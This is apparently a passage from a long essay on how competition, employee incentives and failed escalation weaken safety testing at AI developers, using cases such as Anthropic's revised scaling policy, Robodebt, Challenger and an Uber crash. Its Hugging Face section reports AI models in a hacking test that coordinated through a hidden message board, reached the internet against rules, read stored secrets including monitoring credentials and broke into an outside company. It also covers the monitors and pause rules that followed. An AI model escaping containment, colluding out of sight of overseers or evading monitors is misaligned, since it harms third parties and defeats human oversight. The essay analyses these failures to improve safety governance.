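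The finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's capability, so it is a poor argument for keeping safety tests secret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium, and note that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

### How long companies test

Public evidence suggests that OpenAI has allowed less time for testing as the market has become more crowded, which is consistent with the idea that competition shortens testing. Most of this evidence comes from current or former staff.

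An early complaint came in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. He said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was describing the company's priorities over several years, so his statement doesn't establish how long GPT-4o was tested or whether more time would have revealed a problem.

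In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources.

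An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggesting that it wasn't fair to describe testing as reduced. In the reply Obsolete quotes, the spokesperson gave no figure for how long the tests took.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company may need much less time to test a model that closely resembles its predecessor, and automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks. But some questions take months to answer. For instance, researchers may have to watch volunteers work in a laboratory to find out whether a model helps people with dangerous biology. Anthropic (2026) describes supporting a large trial of this kind and says that more powerful models become available before such studies finish. A developer that allows only a few days for testing must either start these studies much earlier,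 on an unfinished model, or release the model without them.

The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. But Obsolete points out that the company had earlier released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that called it a frontier model. By then, Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. A missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests, but it is what one would expect if companies thought documentation could wait until after launch.

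By July 2026, according to Gizmodo, Mark Chen of OpenAI's management was saying that "release cycles have come down greatly" with faster training. Shorter cycles leave less time to test each model unless the company hires more testers or tests several models at once. A team that tests models one after another has two months for each if there are six a year, but only one month if there are twelve.

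Frequent mandatory tests can leave less time for better ones. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the period to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of doing more thorough tests and improving their methods. Counting assessments alone would make this change look like a cut in testing.

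### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has given the clearest statement of how competition affects a company's safety promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no general promise to pause.

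The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Some stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself.

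Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge while slower studies gave ambiguous results. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case, and the US government had moved slowly. It also thought that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement.

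The argument about competition depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how they would respond if it stopped. Suppose five developers are equally likely to build the decisive model, which has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if Anthropic builds it and a 30% chance if any of the others does. The overall chance is then 26%. If Anthropic drops out and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 30%. But if the remaining four feel less pressure and reduce their own risk to below 26%, everyone is safer. In the race model, where all teams are alike, losing a competitor usually reduces the risk. With μ at 2, e at 1 and no information, going from five teams to four reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 50%. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if Anthropic is considerably more careful than its rivals, which any developer may be tempted to believe about itself.

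In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Removing the pause makes it easier to report a worrying result honestly, but it also means the result has less effect on what the company does.

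Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding similar reports, and that Anthropic would still largely be judging its own progress. They also thought Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They added that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

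Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the new policy. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and they preferred openness about its limits to a promise it would not keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy also had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Some people had still understood the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

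Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. These could do the work of large teams of top researchers or greatly speed it up. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The first promise resembles the race model's result that a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept an appendix on competitors.

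### Pauses during 2026

Developers slowed down in 2026 without waiting for a general agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to the hacking ability of the company's forthcoming Astra model.

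The following month, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that the companies might find it hard to agree. Anthropic began its own pause on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

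These decisions are evidence against the bleakest reading of the race model, in which competition prevents any team from slowing down. They are weaker evidence that competition no longer matters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after its August announcement, so slower training did not mean a long wait for the next product. OpenAI was also so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, and a company that can't serve all its customers may lose less by delaying a new model. Anthropic's pause covers general release, and a developer that keeps training models without releasing them may lose sales but not fall behind technically.

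Both companies can also end their pauses whenever they like. This is the main drawback of not making a binding promise, because a promise matters most when the company would rather break it.

### What employees gain by launching

A company may not get more testing even when it wants it. Suppose that in the earlier example the company would bear all $500 million of the harm, so that another week of tests would be worth $25 million to it. The manager in charge gets a $40,000 bonus if the model launches this quarter, and the extra week would make her miss the deadline. If someone found the flaw after launch, she would lose her job and $200,000 in pay. Her expected loss from launching is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, which is less than the bonus, so she is better off launching. Her expected loss is even smaller if she is likely to move to another company before anyone finds the flaw.

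*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how such incentives worked before the chatbot boom. It draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on the fairness or social effects of AI products. Twenty-one of them were in the United States. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. In several companies, management would create a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models that were about to launch. Some volunteers risked their careers by looking for this bias.

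Volunteers often had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Employers most often judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue, and product teams used measures such as clicks and new users. Such measures don't record a tester's success in preventing a harmful launch, and nobody sees the harm she prevented. Short development cycles also favoured goals that were quick and easy to measure. Interviewees added that their companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them, which disadvantages people whose best contribution is a simple test.

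Some interviewees tried to work within this system. They argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards, or asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out. A few worked at companies that had begun to reward staff for educating colleagues or for taking risks in the public interest.

The sample probably overstates how common the problem is. Rakova and colleagues recruited participants through other participants' recommendations, and everyone they interviewed did responsible AI work, so the participants had reason to think their employers undervalued it. The researchers also recorded only 11 of the interviews and relied on notes for the others.

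Later interviews suggest that the pattern has continued. Most of the algorithm review boards that Hadley and colleagues heard about in 2023 still relied on volunteers, and Reuel and colleagues' 2025 interviews also suggested that which evaluations are run often depends on business value. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (Tuoi Tre News, October 2026) reported a former employee's view that a culture of rapid development makes failures more likely. None of this evidence compares the pay or promotion of people who delay launches with that of people who don't, and that comparison would be much more informative than further complaints.

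Companies could change these rewards fairly cheaply by including testing in performance reviews or tying a manager's bonus to how a product performs a year after launch. They would have to choose the measures carefully. If testers were paid for each fault they reported, they would report many trivial ones. US bank regulators suggested in 2011 paying them for the quality of their reviews, but that requires someone able to judge quality.

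### What makes testing pay

Several forces push the other way, by making a company bear more of the harm or by making tests valuable in themselves.

Legal liability directly raises the company's share of the harm. In the $10 million example, a rule that raised the share from 20% to 50% would make the company run the tests. But victims must be able to prove that a system harmed them, and rejected job applicants, for instance, may not know that a program ranked them. Liability also has little effect on a firm that could not pay the damages.

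Insurance can help with that if the insurer checks what the company does. Suppose the company is liable for everything and buys full cover. An insurer that can verify the extra week of tests could charge $25 million less for a model that has passed them, so the company would gain $15 million by running them. If the insurer can't tell whether the tests took place, it charges the same either way. Insurance then makes the problem worse, because the company saves $10 million by skipping the tests.

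Customers reward testing when they can see the results and would suffer from the faults. A business choosing a coding agent has a motive to test it, often has the skill to do so, and may refuse to buy an unreliable one. TNW reports that OpenAI's revenue from businesses has overtaken its revenue from ChatGPT, which might strengthen this pressure. The pressure is much weaker when the faults harm someone other than the customer. The supermarket chain might be happy with its hiring program for years because it doesn't see how well the good applicants it rejected perform in other jobs.

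Reputation was the strongest motive in the interviews by Rakova and colleagues, ahead of any internal process. Most of the organisations acted only after outside pressure, mainly disastrous press coverage. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 fits this pattern because it followed a public incident. Fear of bad publicity can also lead companies to test thoroughly for faults that journalists would notice, such as offensive language, while neglecting faults that journalists would miss. It can even discourage testing, because looking for a problem may create a document that later embarrasses the company.

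None of these forces reliably removes the advantage of launching before a more careful rival. A legal requirement for every developer could, because each would know that its competitors had to spend time on testing too. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's AI Act have begun to require the most advanced developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Publishing a framework does less to remove the advantage than a common minimum standard of testing would, since a developer that chooses lighter tests can still launch sooner. But if regulators choose the wrong tests for a common standard, every developer will spend time on them, including those that would have chosen better ones.

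## How warnings reach those who can act

More time for testing helps only if somebody acts on what the testers find. Often the person who notices a problem has no power to stop the system, and the person with that power never sees the test results. Escalation means passing a concern from the first person to the second.

### Five links

Suppose a junior recruiter at the supermarket chain opens an application at random and sees that the program has ranked a woman with nine years of night work 1,600th out of 2,000. Five things have to happen before the chain suspends the program:

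1. Noticing. Someone has to see the odd result. A recruiter who opens only the top forty applications never will.
2. Recognising significance. The recruiter has to realise that the program may be marking down everyone with a career break, and hasn't just misread one form.
3. Reporting. She has to tell someone, clearly enough for them to understand what is wrong.
4. Being heard. Her manager has to take the report seriously enough to look into it, even though the chain has already announced the savings.
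5. Authority to stop. Someone who accepts the warning has to be able to suspend the program, or to reach a person who can.

If any of the five links fails, the program keeps running. If each link works 90% of the time, and the links fail independently, a warning gets through only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. One very weak link can lower the figure further. If managers listen to 30% of reports and the other four links each work 95% of the time, about 24% of warnings get through. Making those four links perfect would raise the figure only to 30%.

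A second reporting route helps if it leads to a different person. If two routes each work 59% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 83% of the time. The steps in real routes are unlikely to be independent, though, because when a launch is close, staff may be less willing to report and managers less willing to listen.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 took place while OpenAI was internally testing how well models could hack. The company had left out some of the safeguards it puts on its products, and it relied on keeping the models off the internet. The social scientist Hannes Cools, whom Governance Intelligence quotes, objected to describing the incident as an AI going rogue, because people had decided to switch the safeguards off. People also made several later decisions that could have ended the test before the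 break-in if they had chosen differently. OpenAI describes these decisions in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board where models in separate tests left notes for one another. The team also saw models reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. Either the team didn't recognise the problem, or it wasn't reported properly. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain what the team made of the behaviour or whom it told, so it's unclear which happened.

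On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test and worked out that the models were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This time the activity was noticed and the staff understood much of what was happening, but they did not recognise how much it mattered. Their mistake is understandable, since hacking is expected during a hacking test. OpenAI writes that the staff "advised", which leaves it unclear who would have made the decision if they had wanted to stop the run.

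Late on 4 July, the models' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the passwords and keys the models had been using, and closed the gaps they knew about. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the May team had seen it and the June responders had described it. Because of this reporting failure, the leaders dealt only with the security hole, although the models were also cooperating without permission and would probably look for another one.

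People at OpenAI had the authority to stop the hacking tests and had just done so, but the tests resumed on 7 July. The restart went wrong because whoever approved it lacked information that colleagues already had. By early on 8 July the models were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The alarm that finally led responders to end the test came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the models had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its test on 20 July and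 disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

If the leaders had received the May team's observations on 5 July, they might still have restarted the tests. But they would have had a reason to ask whether the models would try again, which they could not have answered by closing the known gaps.

Most of this sequence of events comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how outsiders see it, although it hired outside advisers to check its main findings and let two other organisations investigate. Its two accounts, published on the same day, differ on an important point. The technical report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. It adds that Alabama's attorney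 general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which may produce the internal messages needed to tell whether the May team raised the alarm. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests, so other companies also need warnings to reach people who can act.

### The emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article.

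These employees had noticed a problem, understood it and reported it to people with authority, but their warning went unheeded, reportedly because of the release schedule. Production pressure can therefore weaken testing even when the company runs every test, because it also affects how managers respond to bad news.

The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed relies on the employees' accounts, and the published extracts don't show whether the executives gave other reasons. OpenAI's reply, as summarised in The Straits Times' copy of the article, was that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on issues people report. This doesn't deny that executives answered in this way. The warning was also close to correct. OpenAI later acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on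 the tests that led to the break-in, although it already covered many training runs and most internal coding work.

Independent security researchers told the Times that they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports.

### OpenAI's new rules for pausing

In August, OpenAI described changes to its incident-handling process, some of which it was still developing. The changes address most of the five links.

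To help staff notice problems, OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. To help staff recognise which problems are serious, it is writing a list of behaviours that they must escalate, called severity triggers, and setting a response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between models. A team that saw a message board would no longer have to judge for itself whether it was important.

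OpenAI also plans to name the teams that must take part in each kind of response. This should help with reporting, because the security staff who fix a vulnerability would be working with the researchers who study the models' behaviour. Finally, it promises to clarify who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The most severe alerts call staff at any hour. Under the most exact of the new rules, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because an engineer no longer needs to prove that something is wrong before interrupting an expensive run.

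The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and needs about 20% more computing power. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and the responders then take their own full 30 minutes, an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run.

If the pausing rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had counted as severe, responders would have had to pause the test by 12:33, about two hours before the models read the stored secrets. But staff did not trace the alert to the hacking test until later, so at 12:33 responders might not have known which test to pause. OpenAI is building tools that could help in such cases, by halting every test of a given type or by ending a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

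The rule's effect on 27 June would have depended on the meaning of "false positive". The staff knew the activity was real, but they might still have called the alert false because they thought the activity was harmless or was what the test was meant to produce. The severity triggers are supposed to prevent this by settling beforehand that unauthorised coordination counts.

Rules for restarting matter as much as rules for stopping, as the decision of 7 July showed. An Alignment Forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 July. The company had suspended internal use of a model that got round its restrictions, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring. OpenAI first tested the monitoring by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged everything the monitoring missed to be of low severity. The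 post criticises the lack of a formal standard for resuming use. Without one, the people who want the model back may also decide how much evidence is needed to restore access.

None of these changes makes executives much more likely to act on a warning. An executive can read and understand a warning and still put the release date first, unless a trigger removes that choice.

### A reasonable stopping rule

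The warnings that mattered are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. A large laboratory may get many alerts about odd behaviour, most of which come to nothing, and it would never finish a test if it stopped for each one. A fair judgement of how it handled a warning depends on what rule a sensible person would have chosen in advance.

Suppose a pause costs $200,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a break-in that nobody stops does $40 million of harm. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%. With 100 severe alerts a year, one of them real, pausing for all of them costs $20 million and prevents $40 million of harm. With 1,000 alerts and still only one real, pausing every time costs $200 million to prevent the same $40 million of harm.

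If responders can clear nine in ten of the false alarms with half an hour of investigation, they pause for about 100 of the 1,000 alerts, at a cost of $20 million, and the rule is worthwhile again. But if they also have a 50% chance of dismissing the real alert, the rule prevents only $20 million of harm on average and barely breaks even. At any higher chance, it costs more than it saves. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published how many comparable alerts its staff were getting in June. They are still a reason for a company to measure how often responders wrongly clear a real alert, as well as how often they pause for nothing. It could run drills in which it plants a known warning and records how far the warning gets and how long it takes.

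The staff on 27 June had reasons to let the test run. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, they had no sign of harm to anyone outside, and stopping would have wasted the run. But OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards because it believed the models could not get out, and evidence that they were moving through the network undermined that reason. Staff could have recognised this without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

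A reasonable rule would therefore have been to stop a test whenever a condition that made it safe to run no longer held. Under that rule, the late-May sighting was an even clearer reason to stop than the June alert, because the team had seen models on the internet when the company meant them to be cut off from it.

The rule would be unworkable if it applied to every attempt to cross a boundary. OpenAI found that models in one training run probed the limits of their environment more and more often. Severe forms of unauthorised communication also increased during the run, although OpenAI says models rarely use side channels to collaborate in training. A company could review attempts in batches and pause immediately only when one succeeds. A false alarm would also cause little disruption if the pause covered only a single hacking test.

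Hindsight can also make the remedies look more effective than they are. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied this incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. A better test would be whether the monitors catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had in mind when tuning them. An earlier alert would also have helped only if whoever received it had decided differently from the staff on 27 June.

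### Robodebt

Australian officials had years to act on warnings about the welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme used automated calculations, without machine learning, to claim money back from people who had received benefits. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

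Averaging works for people with steady earnings but fails for many others. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, but averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, so she appears to owe money.

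The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the warnings about the scheme. In late 2014, before it began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the method might not be consistent with the legislation. In early 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would require a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later stated that none was needed. The commission found that Morrison failed to ask why the advice had changed and allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

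In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the reasoning, and the scheme continued. In 2018, an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told it that the method was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

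The lawyers in 2014 recognised the problem and reported it in writing. The failure came afterwards, among people who had the warning or could have asked for it, and whose budget depended on the savings. A 30-minute rule would not have helped, but a register of legal doubts might have, if each entry had a named owner and the scheme could not start, or continue past a set date, until someone had answered the doubt in writing. An unfinished draft of legal advice would then have stayed on the register as an open question, and officials could not have acted as though no advice existed.

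The objection that critics are judging with hindsight is much weaker here than at OpenAI, because the officials did not need to predict anything to find out whether the method was lawful. They could have asked the Solicitor-General in 2014.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

People may also stop reporting if they think they will lose their jobs for it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

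NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the accounts of three dismissed employees, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an evaluation non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to examine an incident. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

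OpenAI disputes that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released a memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

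Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that has just had a serious security incident has good reason to control who sees the details, and an employee can both raise sound concerns and mishandle documents. OpenAI's statement suggests that contact with the outside evaluators was part of the case against the researchers, which would make the dispute partly about what they were free to tell METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI could settle much of this by giving each researcher a written account of what it believes they did wrong, which they could publish.

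The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose an engineer's job is worth $1 million to her in future pay and shares, and she thinks reporting a concern carries a 2% chance of losing it. The expected cost of reporting is then $20,000. If she sees three colleagues leave for reasons she can't check and raises her estimate to 10%, the expected cost rises to $100,000. She might still report a certain disaster, but she is much less likely to report something odd that is probably nothing, which is how the message board may have looked in May.

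The three researchers say the dismissals have already made colleagues less willing to speak. They are interested parties, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could confirm their claim. As a safeguard, a board committee could review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The committee could see the confidential evidence, and employees would have some assurance that managers had not acted alone.

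### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Companies also don't have to dismiss people to discourage them from speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described the Bing trial in India. In 2024 he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

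The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, but an AI system can be dangerous without anyone breaking a law. Government employees are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend that standard to people who work on AI. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Both were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to pass and strengthen them.

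California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already protects two kinds of report, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee may report a violation of the law, which now includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents may also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to be right.

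That threshold would have been a problem for an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the authorities in late May. The law covers the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, but she would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale from models leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet. Grassley's standard would have been easier to meet. It might bring regulators more mistaken reports, but the same wording has applied to government employees for decades, and a mistaken report does not stop a test.

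SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee's right to sue is a stronger deterrent, because if she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

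The law also limits who can receive a protected report. For reports of catastrophic danger, LawAI lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues responsible for such matters who have the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on the list. So even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for talking to METR, as he believes, this part of the law may not protect him.

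SB 53 does more to get warnings heard. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the act. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires the company to give the person who made a report monthly updates, and to share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning sent this way should reach the board even if an executive would rather keep to the release date. But three months is a long time in AI testing, and OpenAI could have met the quarterly deadline while sharing a report filed in late May with its directors several weeks after the break-in.

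## When shortcuts become normal

People may also dismiss a warning because they have seen the same thing before and nothing bad came of it. Departures from a standard can come to seem acceptable in this way, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

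### The Challenger launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Under the design, the rings were not supposed to be damaged at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them.

Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, looked for the cause and ran tests. The tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup, so the engineers judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with eroded rings, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, no longer with the design. In January 1985, gas got past a first ring on an unusually cold launch. On a flight that April, a first ring in another joint failed completely and gas damaged the backup. Each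 time, the engineers studied the damage and found reasons to think the rings would hold.

Vaughan describes a repeating sequence. A sign of danger appeared. Staff formally acknowledged that the risk had grown, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The safe flight then became evidence in the next review.

In Vaughan's account, nobody knowingly broke a rule. Staff reported the erosion, discussed it in the proper meetings and wrote down their reasons for accepting it. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared cold would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was patchy because gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan may be too generous about that evening, because one Thiokol executive told the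 head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. But a bad decision that night can't explain why NASA had accepted damaged rings for four years.

The run of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If the joints had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely would have been about 38% (0.96²⁴).

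### Recklessness, pressure and drift

Normalisation differs from recklessness, which is taking a risk that one knows to be unacceptable, and from production pressure, which can make people skip a check they still believe in. A manager who would like another week to investigate a model's unauthorised actions, but has a deadline, is under pressure. If she has instead seen the same rate of unauthorised actions in the last three models and now thinks of it as ordinary, she has normalised it and would spend an extra week on something else.

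Pressure makes normalisation easier. Vaughan thought NASA's tight budgets and schedules had shaped what its staff saw as reasonable. But normalisation needs a different remedy from pressure, because someone has to compare current practice with the original standard.

AI developers risk this kind of drift when they judge each model mainly against its predecessor, as OpenAI does. If a company tolerates up to 20% more unauthorised actions in each model than in the one before, the rate can triple in six releases (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), even though each approved increase was small.

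### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo and was testing it on public roads, with one employee, the operator, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

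The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk an explicit goal of crossing the road. Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Its training course used moving dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

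The car had enough room to stop. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres. But the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert during that second. By the end of it, the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

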